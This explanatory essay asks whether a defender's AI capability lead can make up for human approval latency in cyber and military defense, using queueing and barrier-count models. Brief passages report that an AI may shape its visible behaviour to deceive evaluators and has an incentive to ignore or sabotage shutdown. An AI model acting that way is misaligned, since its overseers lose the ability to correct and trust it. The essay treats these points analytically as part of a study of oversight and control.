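# Can a capability lead make up for slow human approval in AI defense?

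## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

AI defense is the use of AI systems to protect a company, a state or the wider world against hostile actors, including other AI systems. In many plans for it, the AI watches for threats, works out a response and recommends it, and a person decides whether it goes ahead. That decision takes time, and an attacker doesn't have to require human approval for its own actions.

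Suppose a hospital's AI monitors its computer network. At two in the morning it detects an unknown AI agent that has stolen an administrator's password and is copying itself from server to server. A minute later it is ready to cut twelve servers off the network and cancel the password. This would also take patient records offline, so the hospital's rules require a duty engineer to approve it first. She needs twenty minutes to wake up, log in, read the evidence and approve the plan. If the intruder can reach and erase the backups in fifteen minutes, the hospital loses them, however good the countermeasure was.

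The hospital is the *defender*, meaning whoever uses AI for protection, and the intruder is the *rival*, which can be a state, a company or an AI system that no human controls. The *approval loop* is the set of steps that require a human's approval. If two systems are otherwise equal, the one that has to wait for approval is at a disadvantage. But a hospital with a much better AI might have noticed the intruder an hour earlier, or closed the security hole a month before the attack, and then a twenty-minute delay would hardly matter. The general claim to test is that a defender that is far enough ahead can keep the approval loop and still win.

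### Measuring the delay and the lead

*Oversight latency* is the time the approval loop adds between the moment an AI system could act and the moment it does. At the hospital it was twenty minutes, because the AI was ready at 2:01 and the engineer approved at 2:21. It excludes the AI's thinking time and the time the servers take to disconnect.

"Oversight" is a loose word for this. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses it mostly for governance and review after the fact, and uses *control* for preventing failures beforehand or while the system is running. By these definitions, the engineer exercises control, while a committee that reads the logs a week later exercises oversight. Only the engineer adds latency, so we can't tell from a company's promise of "human oversight" whether its AI will wait for approval.

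A *capability lead* is how much more the defender's AI can do than the rival's at the same date. Suppose testers plant a hundred flaws in a piece of software, and the defender's AI finds ninety of them while the rival's finds sixty. The defender leads by thirty flaws. *Lead time* is the same gap measured in calendar time. If the rival needs five months to get from sixty to ninety, the lead time is five months. Lead time can change even when the capability lead stays the same. If the rival starts improving twice as fast, the gap today is still thirty flaws, but the rival needs only two and a half months to reach ninety.

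*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, measures a lead in calendar time. The essay is about letting AIs make decisions and do work without waiting for human checks. It gives three months as an example of the lead over outside threats that such AIs might need to keep their successors safe through a period of very fast progress. Redwood Research also warns that the defender might need a very large lead where attack is easier than defense.

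A *compute lead* is an advantage in computing power for training and running AI. A defender with ten times as many chips as its rival can run ten times as many copies of an equally good system, each searching a different part of the defender's software for vulnerabilities. The extra chips don't make the duty engineer read any faster.

The largest lead on the scale is a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term when he argued that the first project to build very advanced AI might gain one. A coalition would have this advantage if it could disable every rival's data centers even when all the rivals worked together to stop it. A hospital can reliably repel one intruder without such an advantage, which is one reason to ask about different kinds of defense separately.

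### Slow reactions and unfinished work

The twenty minutes at the hospital are a *reaction delay*, which means the response arrives late while an attack is under way. The harm depends on how far the attack gets in that time and whether anyone can undo the damage. Manheim and Homewood give bank fraud as a case where a late response is sometimes good enough, because the bank can reverse the transaction. Erased backups can't be recovered if there is no other copy. Manheim and Homewood also give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too quickly for anyone to step in, so engineers set its limits in advance.

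Approval can also leave defensive work unfinished, even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the hospital's AI can write two hundred security repairs a day and the engineers can review forty. After ten days the AI has written two thousand repairs and the hospital has installed four hundred. If the attack comes on the eleventh day, the other sixteen hundred repairs protect nobody, even though no single review took long. This is *lost work*, and the amount depends on how much the reviewers get through before some deadline.

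More staff would eliminate the lost work but barely shorten the reaction delay. Five times as many reviewers could clear all two hundred a day, but waking five engineers at two in the morning instead of one would not get the evidence read five times as fast.

The faster an AI runs, the more work it could do in the time it spends waiting for human approval. Redwood Research suggests that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than thirty times as fast as people. At thirty times human speed, an AI could do 240 hours of expert thinking, or six working weeks, during an eight-hour wait for someone to come to work. It loses all of that time only if everything else it could usefully do depends on the person's answer, because otherwise it can work on other tasks.

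In a worse version of the problem, approvals multiply. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that carries out limited orders and can question its user before and during each one. A commenter on the entry objected that such a system needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The people making those decisions would want advice from AI systems, which would need human decisions of their own, and so on. The commenter feared that the human effort required would then grow exponentially, when one might have planned for a hundredfold increase. Nobody in the exchange estimated the effort for a real organization, so it is hard to know how deep the nesting would go in practice, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the review burden as a fixed percentage.

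A lead helps with delays and with lost work in different ways. Six months of lead time does not shorten a twenty-minute wait for approval, so it helps the hospital at two in the morning only if the hospital used those months to prepare, through measures such as better detection, fewer vulnerabilities, and backups that the network cannot reach. A lead makes up for lost work more directly, because what the defender lacks there is time. If its rival is six months behind, the defender can keep reviewing for roughly six months before the rival catches up.

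Nobody knows how long the real deadline is. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that five other developers will have an AI able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer does. He attributes this to the spread of chips and published algorithms, but the two-year figure is a judgment, not the result of a calculation.

### Why anyone accepts the delay

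The most ordinary reason is that the AI may be wrong. The "intruder" at the hospital might be a new backup program that somebody installed without telling the security team, and cutting off twelve servers would then cause the damage it was supposed to prevent. An engineer who knows about the installation can catch the mistake in a minute.

A harder problem is that the AI itself may not be *aligned*, meaning roughly that it may not be pursuing what its operators want. If someone could verify alignment once and for all, there would be much less need to check individual actions. But good behavior in tests is not enough to verify it because, as MIRI points out, an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behavior to deceive the people watching. The hospital has no way to approve the system as a whole, so it approves actions one at a time. However, Redwood describes a range of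 trust between treating an AI as the worst possible schemer and letting it do everything unchecked, and a defender can choose different points on that range for different tasks.

Approval also keeps mistakes correctable, which connects it to *corrigibility*. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* briefly defines corrigibility as a tendency for AIs to let humans change their values. More broadly, a corrigible AI accepts correction, shutdown and instruction from the humans it answers to. A corrigible hospital AI that is told to reconnect those servers and shut down does so, even if its own analysis indicates that the intruder is still inside.

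AI systems do not have this property by default. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains the basic difficulty: an AI cannot achieve its goals once someone has shut it down, so it has an incentive to ignore, avoid or sabotage the request. Some designs remove this incentive but reduce performance. An AI with *myopic* goals, which looks at most one step ahead, often accepts correction but does worse at its tasks, and known techniques recover only part of the lost performance. A defender that insists on such a design to stay in charge therefore loses some of its capability lead, in addition to the time lost to oversight latency.

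*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues against relying on time and patience to fix the remaining faults in a nearly corrigible AI, with humans finding the faults and the AI helping to remove them. Its author expects trial and correction to clear up the detectable problems quickly, then stop making progress before reaching the main ones. If that is right, an approval loop protects against the errors a reviewer can see, and a long record of sensible approvals gives little evidence about the others.

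The people in the Arbital discussion also disagreed about what the human contributes. The commenter who worried about impracticality proposed an AI that consults its user only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the user would say. On that view, humans supply abilities that early AIs lack, mostly an understanding of other humans, and a strictly superhuman AI would have no reason to involve them. The reply was that humans supply direction, because an AI can be superhumanly good at answering well-defined questions and still pursue bad aims if it has to set its own. If a good prediction of the engineer's answer is as safe as the answer itself, the hospital could cut its latency to almost nothing in most cases and would hardly need a lead. Otherwise, waiting for the engineer is worthwhile however capable the AI becomes.

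None of this helps if the engineer approves changes without judging them. Manheim and Homewood warn that a human in the loop is sometimes there only to satisfy a formal requirement, in a process not designed to respect that person's judgment. They also doubt that live human oversight means much when a language model changes the code of a complex system, since even the system's developers often do not understand what a change will do. In such cases, the defender still faces the full delay but gains little safety. A reviewer with real power creates a different danger, which the Arbital entry calls moral hazard, because an AI that reliably follows orders is a constant temptation to the people who give them.

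### When the plan is too hard to check

Some people conclude that an AI able to protect the whole world could not wait for human approval at all. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky starts from the *pivotal act*, an action large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that such an act would rest on things the AI had worked out and humans had not, so no human could trace all its consequences beforehand, and a reviewer's approval would delay the act without making it safer.

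This argument is more about checking than speed. It applies as much to a reviewer with a month as to one with twenty minutes. It also makes a capability lead partly a disadvantage, because a defender whose AI is further ahead of its rival's is likely to have an AI further ahead of its own reviewers too. Yudkowsky does not recommend letting the AI act without human approval. He thinks a corrigible AI is out of reach on a first attempt, and that a *Sovereign*, an AI that acts on its own judgment and accepts no human veto, is even further out of reach. Anyone who cites him in favor of autonomous defense leaves out half of his position.

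One can accept much of this and still want many humans involved. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* agrees that no act that is both weak and safe would be enough, but favors reaching the same result through a process spread over many institutions. It argues that a single laboratory planning to act alone makes the dynamics between laboratories and militaries more dangerous. It admits that coordinating many institutions would be very difficult. Involving them would presumably also require more people's approval, which would add latency.

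The hospital's case is far smaller, and the argument about uncheckable plans does not apply to it. An engineer can see which twelve servers the AI proposes to disconnect, knows what runs on them, and can plug them back in on Monday. Yudkowsky would answer that defenses of this size will not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI six months later. That is true of disconnecting the servers, but the hospital has a different aim.

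## Where human approval costs time

The hospital engineer's twenty minutes included several steps. In an approval loop, the AI detects a threat, works out a response and briefs a person. The case waits until that person is free, the person decides, and then a person or a system carries out the decision. Better AI makes some of these steps much faster but does not speed up others.

### From alarm to action

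AI speeds up detection the most. White (2026), of the US Army War College, gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon program whose AI tools turn raw sensor feeds into possible targets faster than any analyst could. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, applies the *OODA loop*, a military model that divides a decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It argues that AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides.

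Execution also gets faster if the action happens in software. Disconnecting a server takes a second, while an interceptor missile still has to fly to its target. Oversight latency comes only from the briefing, the wait and the decision before execution.

Suppose the engineer spends ten of her twenty minutes waking up and logging in, eight reading the evidence and two deciding. An AI that writes clearer briefings might cut the reading to four minutes. She would then approve the plan at 2:17 instead of 2:21, and the intruder, which needs fifteen minutes to erase the backups, would still finish first. Even if she could absorb the briefing at a glance, she would need twelve minutes. The hospital could remove most of that time without a better AI by paying someone to stay awake all night.

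The evidence also goes out of date during the wait. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes this problem in military commands, where staff take a few readings of the situation early on, then decide at human pace while it keeps changing. At 2:01 the hospital's AI proposes to disconnect twelve servers. By 2:21 the engineer has approved the plan, but the intruder may be on thirty servers, in which case the plan would no longer contain it. The AI can then ask her again, which starts another wait, or she can approve an aim ("cut off whatever it has reached") and let the AI choose the servers, which means giving up some control over the individual action.

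### How cases pile up

So far the engineer has had only one case to review. If several arrive, each may have to wait for those ahead of it, and this wait can become much longer than the review itself.

The basic result comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. It assumes a single reviewer who takes cases in order, cases that arrive at random and independently of each other, and review times that vary randomly around an average (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution). If the reviewer can clear cases faster than they arrive, then

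mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

where the time in system includes both the wait and the review.

If λ cases arrive each hour and each spends an average of W hours in the system, there are on average λW cases in the system. A new case therefore has an average of λW cases ahead of it. Each of those cases, and the new one, takes an average of 1/μ hours to review, where μ is the service rate. So W = (λW + 1)/μ, which rearranges to W = 1/(μ − λ). We need the assumption about review times so that we can count the half-finished case as a whole one.

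For a reviewer who can clear ten cases an hour, at six minutes each, the formula gives these figures:

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of reviewer's time in use | Mean time from arrival to decision | Average number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 11 | 100% | No limit | Grows by about one an hour |

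As more cases arrive each hour, the delay rises slowly at first and then very steeply, because a reviewer who is almost always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog, and at eleven cases an hour she never clears it.

A more capable AI can therefore make the approval loop slower. Suppose an upgrade lets the hospital's AI notice more problems, so that it proposes 9.5 actions an hour instead of eight. Proposals increase by 19 percent and the average delay quadruples, even if every new proposal is good.

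An upgraded AI can also shorten the queue. It might raise fewer false alarms, which lowers the arrival rate, or write better briefings, which raises the service rate. If clearer briefings let the engineer handle twelve cases an hour instead of ten, then with 9.5 arrivals an hour, the average time from arrival to decision falls from two hours to 24 minutes. Whether a capability lead shortens the queue depends on how the defender uses it, and an AI set to find as many problems as possible will tend to lengthen it.

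The formula is a simplification. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average time at 9.5 arrivals an hour would be about one hour instead of two. Adding a second, equally fast reviewer would cut the two hours to about eight minutes. More staff can nearly eliminate the queue, but the review would still take six minutes.

Real attacks cause longer delays than the formula predicts, because cases come in bursts. If thirty proposals arrive at once, a single reviewer decides the last one about three hours later, even if she was idle beforehand. A rival can cause a burst deliberately by setting off unimportant alarms. The AI can put the most urgent cases first, but then the reviewer relies on its ranking before she has checked anything.

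The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets, according to a magazine investigation reposted by Progressive Hub. He wanted technology to resolve it. One way to do that is to make each review much shorter.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known figure for review time in AI-assisted targeting comes from an investigation that the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published in April 2024. The journalist Yuval Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that the army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and reported personally spending about twenty seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (reprinted in Longreads, 2024).

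Later articles often made this estimate sound more general. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes "the analyst" as spending about twenty seconds, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) describes reviews "as brief as 20 seconds". Both figures come from one anonymous officer's estimate of their own habits. The estimate is worth taking seriously because the officer did the job, but nobody timed a sample of reviews to get it.

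The Israeli military disputes this account. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the relevant definitions under international law. Opinio Juris regards the two accounts as partly compatible. Both describe an initial review by software, but they differ on whether anyone does a proper analysis afterwards. The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence officer who had told the news site Middle East Eye a year earlier that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

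One officer would need about 56 hours to check ten thousand targets at twenty seconds each, and spending an hour on each would take ten thousand hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. An army that wants to approve targets as fast as the AI produces them needs either many more analysts or much less thorough reviews.

Checking the target's sex catches only one kind of mistake. The Inquirer repeats the investigation's claim that Lavender was wrong about ten percent of the time. If so, about a hundred of every thousand people it marked would have been marked by mistake, and any man among them would pass the check. The officer's approval would add twenty seconds and catch almost none of these mistakes.

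A quick approval can still be useful. The hospital engineer who knows about the new backup program needs only a minute because she has a fact that the AI lacks. A reviewer who sees only the AI's own summary of the evidence may have no such fact, however long she looks. The Cipher Brief article argues that redoing the AI's work loses most of its speed, but that a reviewer who doesn't redo it may add little. It allows that such a reviewer may still catch obvious errors of a kind AI systems are bad at recognizing.

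The same article gives an example of rubber-stamping that did not involve AI. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and, to satisfy Pentagon restrictions, hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2025 that the escorts often did not understand what they were entering, so they could not tell a harmful change from a harmless one.

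Reviewers can also become less careful with experience. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when there is evidence against it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that, because of this bias, placing a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with fourteen experts in security, intelligence and AI, and reports that operators review AI output less critically as the systems prove useful. This evidence comes from interviews, not an experiment, but it suggests that a long run of good proposals can make reviewers less likely to catch the first bad one.

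Human intervention can also reduce safety. Kahn gives the example of Navy pilots launching an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, who keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle better than they do and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Whether human approval helps depends on whether people or the machine make fewer mistakes at that task.

A defender could test whether human approval catches mistakes by planting some. If the hospital adds twenty wrong proposals to a month's queue, eighteen rejections would show that the engineers' review stops most of them, while two would show that the wait adds little protection. White suggests a related exercise in which commanders pick machine-generated plans at random and make their staff reconstruct by hand the data and logic behind them.

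### Approving the rule beforehand

*Advance approval* means that a person approves a rule or a class of actions beforehand, so individual actions under it need no further approval. The hospital might decide in January that its AI may disconnect up to twelve servers whenever an unknown program starts copying itself between servers. In March the AI acts at 2:01, and the engineer reviews its actions after she wakes up.

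Armed forces have worked this way for decades. Their *rules of engagement* set out when a unit may use force, so that soldiers don't have to ask headquarters about every shot. Automatic air defense applies the same idea to machines. Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy warships, has a mode in which the crew sets criteria such as the speed, altitude and heading of an approaching object, and the ship fires at whatever meets them. White groups Aegis with the Phalanx gun system and Israel's Iron Dome as systems that predict where a fast threat will be and fire automatically. With such systems, the commander sets the conditions for firing in advance instead of choosing an option in the moment.

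Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on such weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, and it sorts weapons mainly by the human operator's role in selecting targets. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot. When the update came out, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon system.

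The directive also requires senior officials to review new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The policy therefore restricts automatic fire least where defenders have the least time. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who use autonomous weapons must still follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

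This policy may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. The Senate Armed Services Committee also endorsed a bill in June that would write the requirement of appropriate human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

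US military doctrine points toward less human approval of individual actions. Bloomberg reviewed an April 2026 revision of the US targeting manual, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the manual's chapter is about the future and the Pentagon was describing the present.

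Murray and colleagues would not move the human back this far. They would let machines observe, orient and execute at their own speed within limits that a person sets, but they would still have a human decide on the use of force. They consider it unacceptable to give up accountability for that decision to gain speed.

Advance approval also takes time. Somebody has to write the rule, test the system and get the organization to approve both, and a defender who meets a new kind of attack must do some of this again. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarizes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems. The memo allows ten days for a legal review and requires the requester to notify the secretary's front office if an approving office hasn't answered within thirty days. It also directs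 commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. The memo covers approval to have a weapon and doesn't change the rules for operating it. Even so, a defender whose machine reacts in a second may need weeks to get permission for a new machine or a new rule.

After people approve a system, someone has to check whether it still behaves as it did at approval. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October survey in which the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog agency, asked ten officials about ten military AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Ten is a small sample from more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, advance approval continues to apply even if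 the system's behavior changes.

### Which actions need a person

The usual test for approving an action in advance is whether it can be undone. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, would let a military system collect more sensor data or reposition itself without human approval, but require a human to authorize a strike that risks irreversible harm. He wants a mechanism outside the AI model to enforce this restriction, so that an attacker can't remove it by deceiving the model.

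A rough calculation shows why reversibility matters so much. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that the defender avoids by acting now instead of after approval, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. If the reviewer would catch every false alarm, acting at once is better on average whenever

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose nine out of ten of the hospital's alarms are false, losing the backups would cost $5 million, and taking the records offline for twenty minutes would cost $50,000. The expected cost of waiting for approval is $500,000, while the expected cost of acting on a false alarm is $45,000, so the hospital should let the AI disconnect the servers first and ask afterwards, even though it will usually be wrong. Erasing the servers instead would cost $5 million if the alarm is false. That raises the expected cost of acting first to $4.5 million,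 so the AI should wait for the engineer.

The example depends on the $50,000 figure. If a doctor can't see a patient's allergies during those twenty minutes and the patient dies, reconnecting the servers does not undo the death. The person who writes the rule therefore has to consider whether an action is reversible for the people who depend on the machines, as well as for the machines themselves.

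Oktenli also proposes that a system should wait for approval before any high-stakes action and abort if it does not come in time. This is sensible for a missile strike, which can usually still be launched later, but in the hospital case, aborting means losing the backups. And if the system always aborts when it gets no answer, a rival who can jam the link to the reviewer can disable the defense.

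*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that armed forces build AI into command and offensive cyber operations. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded a company that supplies AI training data. The paper warns that the human in the loop could then be reduced to clicking "accept, accept, accept" as events move too fast to follow. It suggests that human approval of every lower-level engagement may matter less than explicit human approval of severe or escalatory attacks.

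Tiers of approval lower the rate at which cases enter the reviewer's queue. If she gets eleven cases an hour and only one in ten is severe, reserving her approval for the severe ones leaves about one an hour. Her average delay falls from unlimited to under seven minutes, and she could spend twenty or thirty minutes on each case. This is probably the best argument for tiers, since they can let her properly examine the remaining cases as well as decide them sooner.

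Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the human backstop mainly because they fear a "flash war", in which a small AI error sets off destructive reprisals before anyone can step in. A financial version happened on May 6, 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to each other so quickly that, by White's account, they erased roughly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes.

But something has to sort the actions at machine speed before a human sees them. If the AI does the sorting, the human reviews only what the AI considers severe. The sorting can also fail when every step is minor. Oktenli points out that harm on the battlefield can come from a sequence of steps that each look permissible. At the hospital, an AI with permission to disconnect twelve servers at a time could do so twenty times in an hour and close the hospital without taking a single severe action. A limit on the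 total, such as twelve servers an hour, would stop that. Such a limit is harder to write for escalation between states, because what counts as escalatory depends on how the other side sees it.

### When events fall outside the rule

A person who approves a rule in advance can judge only the situations she can imagine at the time. The main disadvantage compared with approving each action is that she can't take account of what is actually happening when the rule is applied.

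During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Tornado was returning to base when it met the Patriot system's criteria for an enemy missile, and the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired.

The Tornado case is also a reason not to treat advance approval and human approval as opposites. The people at the controls could have held fire, but they had very little time, and what they knew about the aircraft came largely from the system whose output they were supposed to check.

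The original 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure, along with jamming, decoys and other enemy countermeasures, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The problem remains, because nobody can test a system against a situation that nobody has thought of.

A rule can trigger when it shouldn't, as it did with the Tornado, or fail to trigger when it should. The hospital's rule covers programs that copy themselves between servers. If an intruder stays on one server and quietly changes patients' prescriptions, the rule doesn't apply, and the AI has to wake the engineer. If the rule covered nine out of ten kinds of attack and attacks came at random, the average latency would fall from twenty minutes to two. But an intruder who knows or guesses the rule will choose the tenth kind, and the latency will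 still be twenty minutes.

An intruder can also exploit the rule. To take the hospital's records offline, they need only start a harmless program that copies itself, and the AI will disconnect the servers. White warns that an enemy could exploit military systems in a similar way, by feeding false signals to the sensors to trigger an automatic response the enemy has planned for. He also notes that predictive models learn from past data and cannot predict events unlike any in that data.

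His remedies include making restraint the default under uncertainty and letting commanders change how confident the system must be before it acts. They would require near-certainty in a tense standoff and accept less under heavy attack. This threshold works only if the system's confidence falls when something unfamiliar happens, but a deceived system can be very confident. The Patriot battery that fired on the Tornado had no setting that would have alerted its crew that this target was different.

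## How a lead can make up for a slow response

When no rule approved in advance covers an attack, the defender has to wait for a person. The defense still holds if

time the attack needs to do irreversible harm > time to detect + time to approve + time to respond

A lead barely shortens the approval time, but it can slow the attack, bring detection forward or make the damage repairable.

### Counting barriers

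The numbers in this example are invented. The hospital now pays an engineer to stay awake at night, so approval takes ten minutes instead of twenty. Detection takes three minutes and disconnecting the servers takes two, so the whole response takes fifteen. Five barriers, such as separate passwords and walled-off parts of the network, protect the backups, and the intruder needs four minutes to break each one. The attack therefore takes twenty minutes, which leaves the hospital five minutes to spare.

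Then the rival gets a better AI that breaks a barrier in two minutes. All five barriers fail after ten minutes, while the engineer is still reading the evidence. Seven barriers would last fourteen minutes, which is too short, so the hospital needs eight.

The hospital could improve its own AI instead. With instant detection, the response would take twelve minutes and seven barriers would be enough. If the AI could also disconnect the servers instantly, only the engineer's ten minutes would remain, and six barriers would be enough. Against a rival that breaks a barrier in 24 seconds, the hospital would need 38 barriers with its current AI, and instant detection and disconnection would only reduce that to 26.

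Earlier detection helps much more if it happens before the intruder reaches the first barrier. If the AI sees somebody testing stolen passwords an hour beforehand, the engineer can decide before the intruder has broken anything.

A slow response can matter much less if the damage is repairable. Suppose the hospital copies its records every night to a disk that it then unplugs. An intruder who erases the online backups now destroys at most a day's records, because it can't reach the unplugged disk, however fast it is. Where damage can be made repairable, doing so is probably the best use of a lead, because the hospital no longer has to respond before the intruder acts. The unplugged disk doesn't protect against an intruder who wants to read the records.

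The RAND researcher Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, derived a general version of the barrier count. In his model, the attacker keeps breaking barriers while the defender keeps finding and repairing the broken ones. Every broken barrier is another clue, so the defender finds them faster as they accumulate, and the number of broken barriers eventually levels off. The defense holds if

number of barriers > time to discover and expel the attacker / time to break a barrier

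For the hospital, the ratio is 15/4, or 3.75, before the rival's upgrade and 7.5 after it. Lohn concluded that defenders can act more slowly than attackers if they have enough barriers to make up for the difference.

The same model is less encouraging when there are many attackers. Ten simultaneous attackers break barriers ten times as fast, so the hospital would need 38 barriers even against the slower rival. Lohn calls this "playing whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable for organizations that face many threats, unless they can impose long delays and make repairs quickly. Even a small organization could face many attackers if an AI rival can copy itself.

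The barriers also have to differ from each other. If one stolen password opens all five, together they hold for four minutes instead of twenty. For layers meant to stop attackers outright, Lohn represents similarity as a factor that multiplies the chance of joint failure once for each layer after the first. If five independent layers each fail in one attack out of ten, all five fail in one attack out of 100,000. With a similarity factor of two, all five fail in about one attack out of 6,250.

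Defenders have some control over the attacker's speed. Lohn's later paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), points out that defenders can lock accounts after wrong passwords, slow down encryption, and hold dangerous steps, such as large file transfers, until a human approves them. When a step needs approval, a slow human helps the defense. If nobody can delete the hospital's backups without the engineer's approval, the intruder has to wait for her too, and if she never answers, the backups survive. The drawback is that legitimate users also have to wait.

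### When discovery is uncertain

The barrier count treats the response time as fixed, but some nights the AI detects an intruder in ten seconds and other nights it takes an hour. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates the probability that an attacker gets through before the defender finds it:

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

Here

- L is the probability that at least one attack succeeds,
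- λ is the rate at which the defender discovers an attacker (one discovery every five minutes on average means λ = 0.2 per minute),
- τ is the time an attacker needs to get past one defense,
- n is the number of defenses, and
- N is the number of attacks.

Lohn calls the product λτ the *defensive speed advantage*. If it is above one, the defender usually discovers an attacker in less time than the attacker needs to pass one defense. If it is below one, the defender is at a disadvantage.

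The formula assumes that the defender is equally likely to discover the attacker in any minute. The probability of staying hidden for τ minutes is then e^(−λτ). The attacker has to stay hidden that long at each of n defenses, so we raise this probability to the power n and get e^(−λτn). One attack fails with probability 1 − e^(−λτn). If the N attacks are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − e^(−λτn))^N. Subtracting this from 1 gives L, the probability that at least one attack succeeds.

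The main change AI might bring is to make attack attempts independent of one another. Lohn observes that the copies in today's mass attacks, such as worms, typically all fail or all succeed against a given target because they all try the same trick. If intelligent attackers each try something different, each of a million attempts has a separate chance of success.

Lohn's paper has no approval step, so we add one here. Let λ be one divided by the average time for the whole response, including detection, approval and action. Without approval, the hospital takes five minutes on average to respond, so λτ = 4/5 = 0.8 against the slower rival. With approval, it takes fifteen minutes on average, and λτ falls to about 0.27. A single attack on five barriers succeeds about 2 percent of the time without approval and 26 percent with it. By the simple count, five barriers would hold, but that count ignored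 the nights when the response is slower than average.

We can also calculate how many barriers the hospital needs to keep the probability of any successful attack at or below 1 percent:

| Number of independent attacks | No approval, 4 minutes per barrier | Approval, 4 minutes per barrier | Approval, 2 minutes per barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 44 | 87 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 70 | 139 |

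Approval triples the response time, so the hospital needs about three times as many barriers to compensate. This trade-off is linear because λ, τ and n appear in the formula only as a product. If λ falls to a third, tripling n restores the product. Similarly, the hospital needs twice as many barriers if a rival breaks them twice as fast.

The number of attacks matters much less. With approval, defending against a thousand attacks instead of one takes 26 more barriers, and defending against a million takes another 26. Each added barrier in this case cuts an attack's chance of getting through by about 23 percent, so adding barriers at a steady rate offsets exponential growth in attacks.

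The same exponential effect weakens a defender that slows down without adding barriers. With 24 barriers and no approval step, the hospital can face about two million attacks before the risk of a breach reaches 1 percent. If it adds the ten-minute approval and changes nothing else, it can face only six.

Lohn also concludes that a few more defenses can offset an enormous speedup, even a millionfold one. That result applies when attack and defense speed up by the same factor, which leaves λτ unchanged. A defender whose response includes ten minutes of human work can't speed up by that factor, so its λτ falls as the rival accelerates. (The calculation also seems to confuse the chance of catching an attacker with the chance of missing one. When λτ is one, correcting this changes the number of attacks by less than a factor of two, so it doesn't affect the conclusion much.)

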